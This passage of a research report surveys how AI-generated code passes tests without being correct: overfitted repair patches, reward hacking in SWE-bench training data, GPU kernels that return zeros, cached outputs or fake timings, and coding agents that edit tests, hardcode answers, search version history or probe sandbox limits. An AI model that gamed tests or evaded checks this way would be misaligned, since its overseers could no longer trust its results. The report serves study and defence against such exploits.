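Qi and colleagues judged each patch by analysing it. Smith, Barr and colleagues instead used a second set of tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (also 2015). They collected 998 faulty programs that students submitted in an introductory C course. Each of the six assignments asked for a short program, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, and had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. The researchers produced the other mainly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise a program's branches, on the instructor's reference solution.

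When a repair tool used the instructor's suite, the generated suite provided the held-out tests. For about 60% of the faulty programs, GenProg found a patch that passed every test it was given. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) had similar results. When a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

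One faulty median function shows how this happened. It returned no answer for the inputs 2, 0 and 1. GenProg, working this time with the KLEE suite, produced a patch that included these lines, where `n1`, `n2` and `n3` are the three inputs:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the suite's six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its median happened to be the third number, so the patched function passed. Given 6, 2 and 8, however, the function returned 8 instead of 6, although the student's original version had handled this input correctly. The KLEE suite exercised every branch of the reference solution, but that did not ensure it would test the patch's shortcut.

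The origin of the tests made a large difference. Patches built with the instructor's suite did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated suite did on the instructor's. Larger samples of the instructor's suite also produced better patches. GenProg's removal of unnecessary edits did not reduce overfitting, and combining several patches by majority vote helped slightly at most.

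Students new to programming had the same problem. They could submit as often as they liked and saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Their final programs also failed some held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so these percentages may not apply to large software. The comparison does show that people can overfit to a test suite they have never seen if they use its score to decide when to stop.

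### Wrong patches in the training of coding models

If the tests used in reinforcement learning accept wrong code, a model can earn its reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often such tests accept a wrong solution. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and was corrected and extended in November.

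Its main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with an issue description, tests, and the "gold patch", the fix that the project's developers wrote. Rajan defines an exploit as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch, and calls a task hackable if it has at least one. This definition mostly captures the overfitted code described in the first section. It would miss a platform exploit that gives the same answers as the gold patch on the test machine.

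Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model received the description, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with a warning not to reproduce it. It wrote passing patches for 14 of the 49 tasks, and the original version of the audit counted all 14 as hackable, a rate of 28.6%. But for three of those tasks, every passing patch was the same fix as the gold patch, so the corrected rate is 11 out of 49, or 22.4%.

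To make this correction, Rajan first compared the text of the patches, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. For each remaining task, another model then wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both the gold patch and the candidates. Some of the confirmed exploits were crude. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy looked up which functions had called it and applied the fix only if it found the names of two test functions. A patch for the web framework Django always returned the word "memoryview" instead of the contents of a block of memory.

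The exploit rate depends heavily on the attacking model. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits for an average of 57.8% of the same tasks over three runs. When Rajan withheld the excerpt from the gold patch, the average fell to 32.0%. Of the 91 passing patches in that setting, 28 matched the gold fix, which may have been because the model remembered the fixes from its training or because the correct fix was the shortest way to pass.

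A patch that differs from the gold patch is not always wrong, since an issue can have more than one valid solution. Rajan read the 20 passing patches from the first attack that did not match the gold text and judged those for 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) to be genuine hacks. If an exploit must also behave differently from the gold patch on an input that the issue describes, the figure is 4 tasks (8.2%). The tasks came from only two projects, so these rates are not reliable estimates for the whole benchmark.

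These attacks show what the tests allow, but a model that is trying to solve the task may produce wrong patches less often. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, which included an agent's work only if the final patch passed the tests. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the gold fix on an input that the issue described. A model reviewed the 169 and classified 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of all 873. Most of the others had harmless differences, such as the order of the output. One wrong patch recognised the seeds that the tests gave to a random number generator and returned answers from a stored table.

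The corresponding share was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a sample from a third. No person checked these verdicts, and two model reviewers differed noticeably on the first set. They agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, but 10.5% were called wrong by at least one of them.

### Repairing the tests

A test added to catch a wrong patch can itself be wrong. Rajan asked Sonnet 4 to write such tests and first ran them on the gold patch, the developers' own fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly failed it. One asserted that Django's `escape()` function decodes special characters in web pages, when it encodes them. Others had different faults, such as passing the same argument twice. A pipeline that added these tests without checking them would have rejected that fix.

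A second model judged whether each new test blocked its target. In the run where nobody first checked the tests against the gold patch, it marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but Rajan confirmed only one repair by running the tests. Across all the runs, execution could settle 61 of the model's positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. The pipeline also had a fault like one in GenProg's harness. If parts of a patch did not fit the code, a script silently discarded them and ran the tests on the rest.

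Repair worked better when Rajan accepted a test only if it passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong one. Further searches of the first training set brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, and the revised pipeline produced a verified test for 290 of them. Each such test blocks one known mistake but gives little evidence of how many others the suite still accepts.

### Tests that reject correct code

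Test suites can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description had not requested. One problem, for instance, came from a set of changes that fixed three issues in a mathematical function. The description covered only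 one, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full set of 500, and there may be more outside the audit. A pass on a flawed problem can also be suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

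When tests reject correct programs, exploits make up a larger share of the programs that pass. In the previous section's example of a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about one passing program in eleven was an exploit. If narrow tests reject four out of five correct programs but still accept every exploit, the share rises to one in three.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A few months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

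The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro then spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and confirmed that the tests for 23 of them still passed a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two that the tests tried.

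## How has AI-generated GPU code passed its tests without being correct?

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI systems, and the small programs they run, called kernels, are hard to write well. Because a faster kernel saves money on every run, many groups now generate kernels with language models and keep the fastest ones that pass a test. Their reports contain the best-documented collection of AI-generated programs that pass tests without being correct.

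Several features of GPU code generation favour exploits. Kernels are judged on speed, and one that skips part of a computation is usually faster than one that does all of it. The platform also guarantees little about how code will behave. A GPU runs thousands of threads in no guaranteed order, newly allocated memory may still hold old data, and the result of exceeding a hardware limit can depend on the version of the supporting software. The tests accept any output close to a reference solution's and usually try only a few random inputs.

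### How KernelBench checks a kernel

Most of the published cases involve KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues presented in *KernelBench* (2025). It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as multiplying two matrices, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task provides a reference solution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model sees this program, including the function that generates the test inputs, and must write a faster replacement with the same output. The harness then does the following:

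1. It generates random input tensors (arrays of numbers) of a fixed shape and runs the reference solution on them.
2. It runs the new program on the same inputs and compares the two outputs number by number. It repeats this for five sets of inputs.
3. If the outputs agree every time, it runs the new program three times to warm up and then times 100 runs. The speedup is the reference's average time divided by the new program's.

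The numbers do not have to agree exactly. For each number y in the reference output and the corresponding number ŷ in the new output, the harness requires

|y − ŷ| ≤ τ + τ · |ŷ|

where τ is the tolerance. According to Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, KernelBench currently sets τ to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit formats. Some users of the benchmark choose their own values.

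Tests need a tolerance because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 gives 10,000,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10,000,000. If the program adds the two small numbers first, the total is 10,000,001. A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads, so it adds in a different order from PyTorch.

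Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, estimate that such differences can reach about 0.0006 on KernelBench's larger tasks, and they set the tolerance τ to 0.001 for 32-bit numbers. When they tightened it to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop to rounding in long sums. If they are right, the stricter test rejected correct kernels.

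Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether five sets of inputs were enough by running 100 generated kernels on 5 sets and again on 100 sets. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 had outputs of the wrong shape or did not compile or run. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so they kept five sets. But all the inputs for a given task had the same shape and came from the same random generator, so the experiment could not reveal a kernel that fails only on a different kind of input.

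### When zeros count as a correct answer

The term τ · |ŷ| scales with the output, but the other τ is constant. If every correct value is smaller than τ in magnitude, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. Agarwal and colleagues checked 60 single-operation tasks and found that returning zeros would pass 4 of them in 16-bit precision and 2 in 32-bit precision.

One of these tasks is the softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average correct value is about 0.0000025. The 16-bit tolerance is 4,000 times larger than that average.

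Two kernels in the team's own results passed this task with wrong answers. One divided each row into pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied the softmax to each piece separately, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.741 was believable, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The team investigated it only because no kernel could do the task that fast. The benchmark's separate check for cheating looks for calls to ready-made library functions, and neither kernel made any. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without training against the benchmark.

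Agarwal and colleagues propose judging the error relative to the size of the whole output:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in y. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and test known properties of the operation, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. The relative error check and the property check would each catch both bad kernels. The check on how much was written would miss the kernel that worked in pieces, because that kernel filled its whole output, although they state that any one of the three checks catches both.

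Stricter checking also introduced mistakes. At one point the team's verifier gave the reference and the new program different random weights, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%.

### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

The problem became widely known in February 2025, when the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate PyTorch code into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform, and then improved the kernels by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had passed because of a flaw in the evaluation.

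Sakana AI acknowledged this within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. According to a fuller version of the statement, reposted in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said that it had strengthened the harness, and promised to revise its paper.

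In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the system and a new benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and obtained an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks that allowed exploits, the average fell to 1.49x. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's check had false speedups of 50x to 120x.

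KernelBench tests each task with one input configuration. Robust-kbench uses several, along with different initial weights, so a kernel cannot depend on one setting. It also measures time in more than one way and tests the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights during training. On these tasks, the system's kernels were at most about 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass.

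Lange and colleagues also had language models review each kernel before testing it on a GPU. One reviewer looked for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for numerical errors, and their verdicts were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively. The researchers tuned each reviewer on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The reviewers were useful for deciding which kernels to test first, but they missed too many errors to replace the tests.

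The original archive of about 30,000 kernels remained available, and other researchers have had to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana AI's. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct Sakana AI kernel. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next-fastest.

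### Leftover answers and misleading clocks

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's later *KernelBench v0.1* lists the exploits the KernelBench team had seen most often. One is the harness exploit from the first section, which finds the reference solution's answer in leftover memory. When the generated program requests memory for its output, it can receive the block that the reference has just used, with the answer still in it. The program then passes if it computes nothing and leaves the block untouched.

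Another pattern makes a kernel appear faster than it is. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a program can continue while the GPU is still busy. A simple harness records one timestamp on the default stream before the kernel and another after it. If the kernel puts its work on a second stream, the two timestamps are almost the same and the measured time is very short. The work still finishes before the harness compares the outputs, so the answer is correct.

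The remaining patterns on the list produce correct answers but avoid the assignment. The model calls PyTorch's own fast routines instead of writing a kernel, or it writes a kernel and never calls it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar behaviour during reinforcement learning. Some programs computed the result with PyTorch and then passed it through a custom kernel that only copied it, and others added zeros and multiplied by ones. Such code is safe to run, but it makes the model appear better at writing kernels than it is.

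*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against hardware limits, gives an idea of how often each kind occurs. Its automatic checks and a reviewing language model together rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the harness's timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
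| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |

The largest group relied on the tests' tolerance for numerical error. For example, some kernels computed with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers and converted the result back at the end, and the extra rounding error was small enough to pass. The counts include only the cases that the checks detected, so the true share may be higher.

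*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tries to avoid several of these problems by testing a kernel inside a complete AI application. A separate process measures the application's response time and the accuracy of its answers. If a kernel hides work on another stream, that work either adds to the response time or finishes too late and makes the answers less accurate.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rejected 43 of KernelBench's tasks, some because their outputs were nearly constant or too small for the tolerance. KernelBench v0.1 later fixed many of the benchmark's tasks, replacing only those considered beyond repair. It also enlarged many, because some had finished in microseconds and the measured time was mostly the time taken to start the kernel. But enlarging a softmax makes it easier for a wrong output to fall within a fixed tolerance, because a longer row has smaller entries.

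### A function that returned its input

Zhang and colleagues recorded their highest speedup, a factor of 374, for a program that did no arithmetic. The task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5's program checked whether the input had the test's shape, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it unchanged, which passed the test.

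For any other shape, the program ran a proper ReLU kernel, so testing more shapes would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because good kernels are often written for one particular size, with a slower general version for everything else. They changed the numbers instead, testing each kernel on the original inputs, the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the inputs with their signs reversed. The sign reversal exposed the ReLU program at once.

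They regard the shape check as evidence of deliberate cheating. It does show that the program was fitted to the test configuration, but many legitimate kernels are too. The program is wrong because it assumes that every number is positive, which the task did not guarantee. It is overfitted code in the sense used in the first section, whatever produced it.

The researchers tested seven models on all 250 tasks. On 35 tasks, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the standard check but failed one of the new checks. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses precision, and its error reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

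The new tests account for only part of the paper's headline result, a fall in GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. The researchers also turned on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch that is off in the usual comparison. For sequences of operations, the faster mode reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The tests mattered more for single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17 with the faster mode still off.

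After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models reviewed their code, and both flagged the same six. The researchers read these and judged two to be legitimate and four to be exploits. One of the four was supposed to multiply each column of a large table of predictions by its own target, then average a function of the results, but it multiplied each row instead. With random numbers and over a billion entries, the correct and incorrect averages are almost equal, so the kernel passed the tests on all four kinds of input.

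Probably more than four of the 453 kernels are incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two reviewers, flagged another eight on its own. The paper describes these as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance, but does not count them as exploits.

### Returning an answer computed earlier

A kernel can also avoid computation by reusing stored outputs. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI coding agents wrote kernels for parts of large language models. Early in the project, the agents reported speedups of more than 1,000x for one of these parts. An agent had added a cache that looked up past outputs by the identity of the input tensor. The harness ran each kernel many times with its inputs at the same memory addresses, so the kernel computed the answer once and returned the stored copy in later runs.

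Every answer was correct during the test, but a kernel that looks up stored answers by the input's memory address would be dangerous in a real application. Programs often reuse memory for new data, and the kernel would then return the answer for the old data. A test could expose this by putting new numbers at the same address. Copying the input to a new address for each run would not produce a wrong answer, but it would remove the false speedup, because the kernel would have to compute each result again.

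Luo and colleagues responded by telling every agent not to store outputs by input identity or reuse results between runs. If a kernel relies on a cache that would also work in practice, the agent must report the kernel's speed with the cache empty and with the cache full. These instructions make exploits less likely but do not detect them, and no person on the project reviewed the kernel code.

### Wafer's missing 256 bytes

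In January 2026 Wafer, which sells tools for writing kernels, published an account of an exploit in its own work. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) is the only source for the incident, but it includes the main part of the code and enough figures to check much of the account.

The company's AI agent had written a kernel for AMD's MI300X processor that combined three steps of a KernelBench task: multiplying the input by a 16,384 × 16,384 table of weights, applying dropout (which randomly sets some values to zero during training), and taking the softmax of each row. The kernel passed the test, running in 0.020 milliseconds, nearly 105 times faster than PyTorch.

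The fault was that the kernel used too much shared memory, a small, fast memory that a group of threads has in common. The MI300X allows each group 65,536 bytes. One row of results filled that space exactly (16,384 × 4 bytes), and the kernel also declared two arrays of 128 bytes each, bringing the total to 65,792 bytes. Wafer reports that ROCm 6, AMD's software for running GPU programs, launched the kernel without warning. The two arrays then lay outside the permitted memory, and the output was garbage.

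The garbage output passed because Wafer's tolerance, 0.001, was much larger than the correct values. A softmax over 16,384 entries has an average value of 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, and the correct outputs were near this figure. The test therefore accepted any number from 0 to slightly more than 0.001, including values 17 times the correct size.

Wafer's explanation doesn't fully account for the 0.020-millisecond runtime. Misplacing 256 bytes would corrupt the results, but the code shows that the kernel should still have done the whole multiplication first, which takes far longer. It probably stopped early or never ran properly. Wafer itself later used the phrase "silent kernel failure" in its error message for such cases.

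The company's engineers noticed the kernel because its speed looked implausible. They reran their existing checks by hand, and it still passed. With the same inputs, it crashed immediately under ROCm 7, the next version of the platform, which checks the size of a memory request before starting a kernel. The kernel was not a platform exploit, because its answers were wrong even on the version where it passed. It passed only because the earlier version let it run and the checks were too weak to catch the errors.

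Wafer then added a test that also works on the older version. Its harness already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs. It now keeps them and requires every run on the same input to produce exactly the same numbers. The new test caught the faulty kernel because its output depended on data outside its permitted memory, and that data changed from run to run.

Comparing repeated runs takes little effort because it needs no reference solution, but it detects only outputs that vary. It misses zeros, stored answers and the ReLU program's unchanged input, which are the same every time. The test can also reject correct kernels, because some add up the contributions of many threads in whatever order the threads finish, so the rounding differs slightly between runs.

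### Comparing the time with the hardware's limit

Wafer's engineers and Agarwal's team both became suspicious because a kernel was too fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends turning this suspicion into a calculation. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations, F, and move a certain number of bytes, B, to and from the GPU's main memory. If the chip can perform at most P operations and move at most W bytes per second, then the kernel's running time T satisfies

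T ≥ max(F/P, B/W)

One example from Stanford is multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100. This takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, because each step is a multiplication and an addition. At the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is less than 0.14 milliseconds, either it did not do the full computation or the timing is wrong.

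Wafer made a similar calculation and overstated the ratio, though the claimed speed was still impossible. It counted about 34 billion operations in 0.020 milliseconds, or 1,700 trillion per second, and called this roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak. AMD's data sheet gives the peak for 32-bit arithmetic as 163.4 trillion operations per second, so the ratio is about 10. Counting multiplications and additions separately, as in the Stanford example, gives about 69 billion operations and a ratio of 21.

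At AMD's peak rate, 69 billion operations take 0.42 milliseconds. Wafer's figures imply that PyTorch took about 2.1 milliseconds, so no kernel using 32-bit arithmetic could have been more than about five times faster. The weights occupy 1.07 gigabytes, and AMD gives the chip's peak memory bandwidth as 5.3 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes at least 0.2 milliseconds. Even a kernel that improperly computed in lower precision could not have read them in 0.020 milliseconds.

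The ReLU program fails the same test. Its input contains 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. A real ReLU must read them all and write as many back, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the Nvidia H200 that Zhang and colleagues used. For a 374-fold speedup to be genuine, PyTorch would have had to take about a second, but the Stanford researchers measured about 7 milliseconds for their enlarged ReLU task on the slower H100.

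A high speedup is weaker evidence than an impossible time, because it also depends on how slow the reference is. Luo and colleagues' final kernel for selecting the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text was 1,101 times faster than its PyTorch reference. But the reference was so unoptimised that FlashInfer, an existing library of kernels, was 52 times faster than it. The new kernel also skipped the scoring when a text had no more than 2,048 tokens, which is correct because all of them would be selected anyway.

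The speed limit must be calculated from the task itself, because the reference solution may do unnecessary work. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose output is always zero. One forces every number to be at most 0 and then at least 0. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that returned zeros for all three tasks, with speedups of up to 235 times. These programs were correct for every input, but a limit calculated from the reference code would have flagged them as impossibly fast. The researchers removed the tasks from the benchmark.

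A wrong kernel's speed can also be well within the limit. The softmax that worked in pieces was only 1.741 times faster than PyTorch, and its error was found by adding up the rows of its output. The kernel that multiplied rows instead of columns was 8.3 times faster, and its error was found by reading its code.

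## What happens when the code exploits the test program itself?

A test harness is an ordinary program, and the code it tests can often change it. Many harnesses for Python load the submitted file into their own process (a running program with its own area of memory), call the function under test and compare what it returns. Python lets any code in a process replace functions that other parts of the process use. KernelBench, for example, can measure speed with a standard Python clock function. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a submitted kernel can replace that function with one that always returns zero. The harness then calculates an infinite speedup, however slow the kernel is.

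Running the submission in a separate process is not enough if it can still write to the harness's files. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps, often work in a folder that also contains the tests. An agent can then change an expected answer or delete a test that its program fails.

Published cases fall into a few kinds. The submission may alter the tests or the code that runs them. It may tamper with something the verdict depends on, such as the clock, the comparison or a system program that the harness calls. It may recognise a test and return a prepared answer. Or the agent may look for the official solution on the machine or the internet and submit it.

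Running more tests does not help catch a program that makes the test harness report success regardless of the test results. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, 899 are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and one manipulates the harness in this way. With 100 random tests, about five of the 899 wrong programs pass. With 1,000 tests, practically none of them do, but the program that manipulates the harness still passes.

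An incomplete oracle can have the same effect without any tampering. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how GenProg, a program-repair tool, once produced a sorting program that returned an empty list. The program passed because the harness checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list always counts as ordered.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Segal and colleagues measured how many tasks models can pass this way. They took 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the checks without doing the work. The models could not see the checking code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Another model separated these exploits from genuine solutions. The researchers checked its classifications by hand for the first 49 tasks and found no false alarms.

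Those models were following an instruction to cheat. To find out how often models exploit tests without one, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks that no program can pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with 103 hard programming-contest problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. A language model then altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task, in two ways:

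- In the *one-off* version, it changed a single expected result. If f(2) should be 4, the test demanded 5.
- In the *conflicting* version, it kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so that f(2) had to be both 4 and 5.

The researchers instructed the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violated the specification. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that passed with the developers' own fix or with the program unchanged. They also removed tasks whose original fix failed in their test environment, which left 349 tasks.

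OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Violations were far rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. All three models date from 2025.

The methods differed between developers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 also used three other methods, each in more than 14% of passes. They wrote special cases for the tests, kept hidden records so that the same call could give different answers, or returned objects that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with.

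A pass doesn't prove that the model meant to cheat, because it may have misread the task. But the passes did depend on the model seeing the tests. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero.

### What models do when an honest solution exists

Exploits were much rarer in Gabor and colleagues' experiment, where most of the tasks had an honest solution. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems, with the tests and the test script in the same folder. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5) stored test answers in its program in 0.7% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) did so in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script in 0.7% of cases. In addition, 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions were "heuristic solutions", such as programs that solved small inputs properly and returned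 a fixed answer for large ones. These are overfitted code in this report's terms.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. On these problems, Codex stored test answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the direction of the result is consistent with ImpossibleBench, where honest work could not succeed either.

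A May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in the exploit rate over time across all developers, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of the same problems without exploits, so the exploits may simply have moved to harder tasks.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 20 harder tasks of this kind, taken from the source code of Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection and did not appear in public benchmarks. Each model tried every task three times. Gui blocked the network, made the files read-only and removed all later versions of the code from the project's history, so the models had no existing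 solution to find.

Nearly every model looked for one anyway. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels:

1. At the lowest level, the model looked for later versions of the code on the project's other branches or tried to download the fix.
2. At the next, it searched the version-control system's internal storage for deleted versions.
3. At the highest, it searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy or for hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running.

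In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that whoever built the benchmark might have left the fix in the stored history. It then worked through all three levels.

The searches for a solution clustered on the harder tasks, which Gui identified by how much a model's score varied between runs. No model searched when the task was to correct a malformed email address or add a file-type label. Seven of the eight did when fixing a check in LLVM's code for writing debugging information, where scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, made no searches apart from some package queries that were a normal part of one task. OpenAI's models were not compatible with Gui's software, so the study does not cover them.

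In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models exploited the altered tests more often when the original task was easy. The two findings are compatible because, in both studies, models used exploits when honest work had stopped bringing them closer to a pass. On an easy task with a contradictory test, a model quickly reaches the point where only that test still fails. On a hard task it may never get that far, and it must understand a good deal of the code even to cheat.

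Gui believes models learned to search for solutions by training in environments that contained them. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training. Some of the actions the study counts, such as listing installed libraries, can also be ordinary engineering.

When the solution is available, these searches often succeed. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested three open models on 300 public tasks in nine programming languages. With normal instructions and internet access, the models tried to obtain the existing fix in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved the task with the help of such a shortcut in 72.1% of its runs. With the network blocked, it still tried in about 90% of runs but solved only 26.3% with a shortcut, mostly because it could no longer download anything. It could still write out fixes it remembered from training.

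The normal instructions did not forbid looking up the fix, and a human engineer might well do it. A copied fix is usually correct code, but passing the tests with one gives a false measure of the model's ability. Extra tests cannot reveal the copying because the developers' own fix passes them too.

### Held-out tests, edit detection and AI judges

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting exploits. They held back 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), recorded any change to the test files, and asked AI judges to read each problem and the submitted program. A person reviewed every flagged submission.

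The held-out tests flagged a program if it passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. This happened 14 times across the three agents. Seven of these programs were exploits, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The tests missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed everything because the benchmark had few tests of the kind that would break them. They also missed exploits that failed a visible test. Claude Code sometimes wrote exploits like this, which stored answers for only a few tests and failed the rest.

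Edit detection flagged only Gemini CLI, which had deleted the test script in several runs, apparently to tidy up after its program passed, and modified the script in one. Its programs in these runs were correct. Edit detection reliably shows that a file has changed, but it cannot detect stored answers or a program that interferes with the harness while running.

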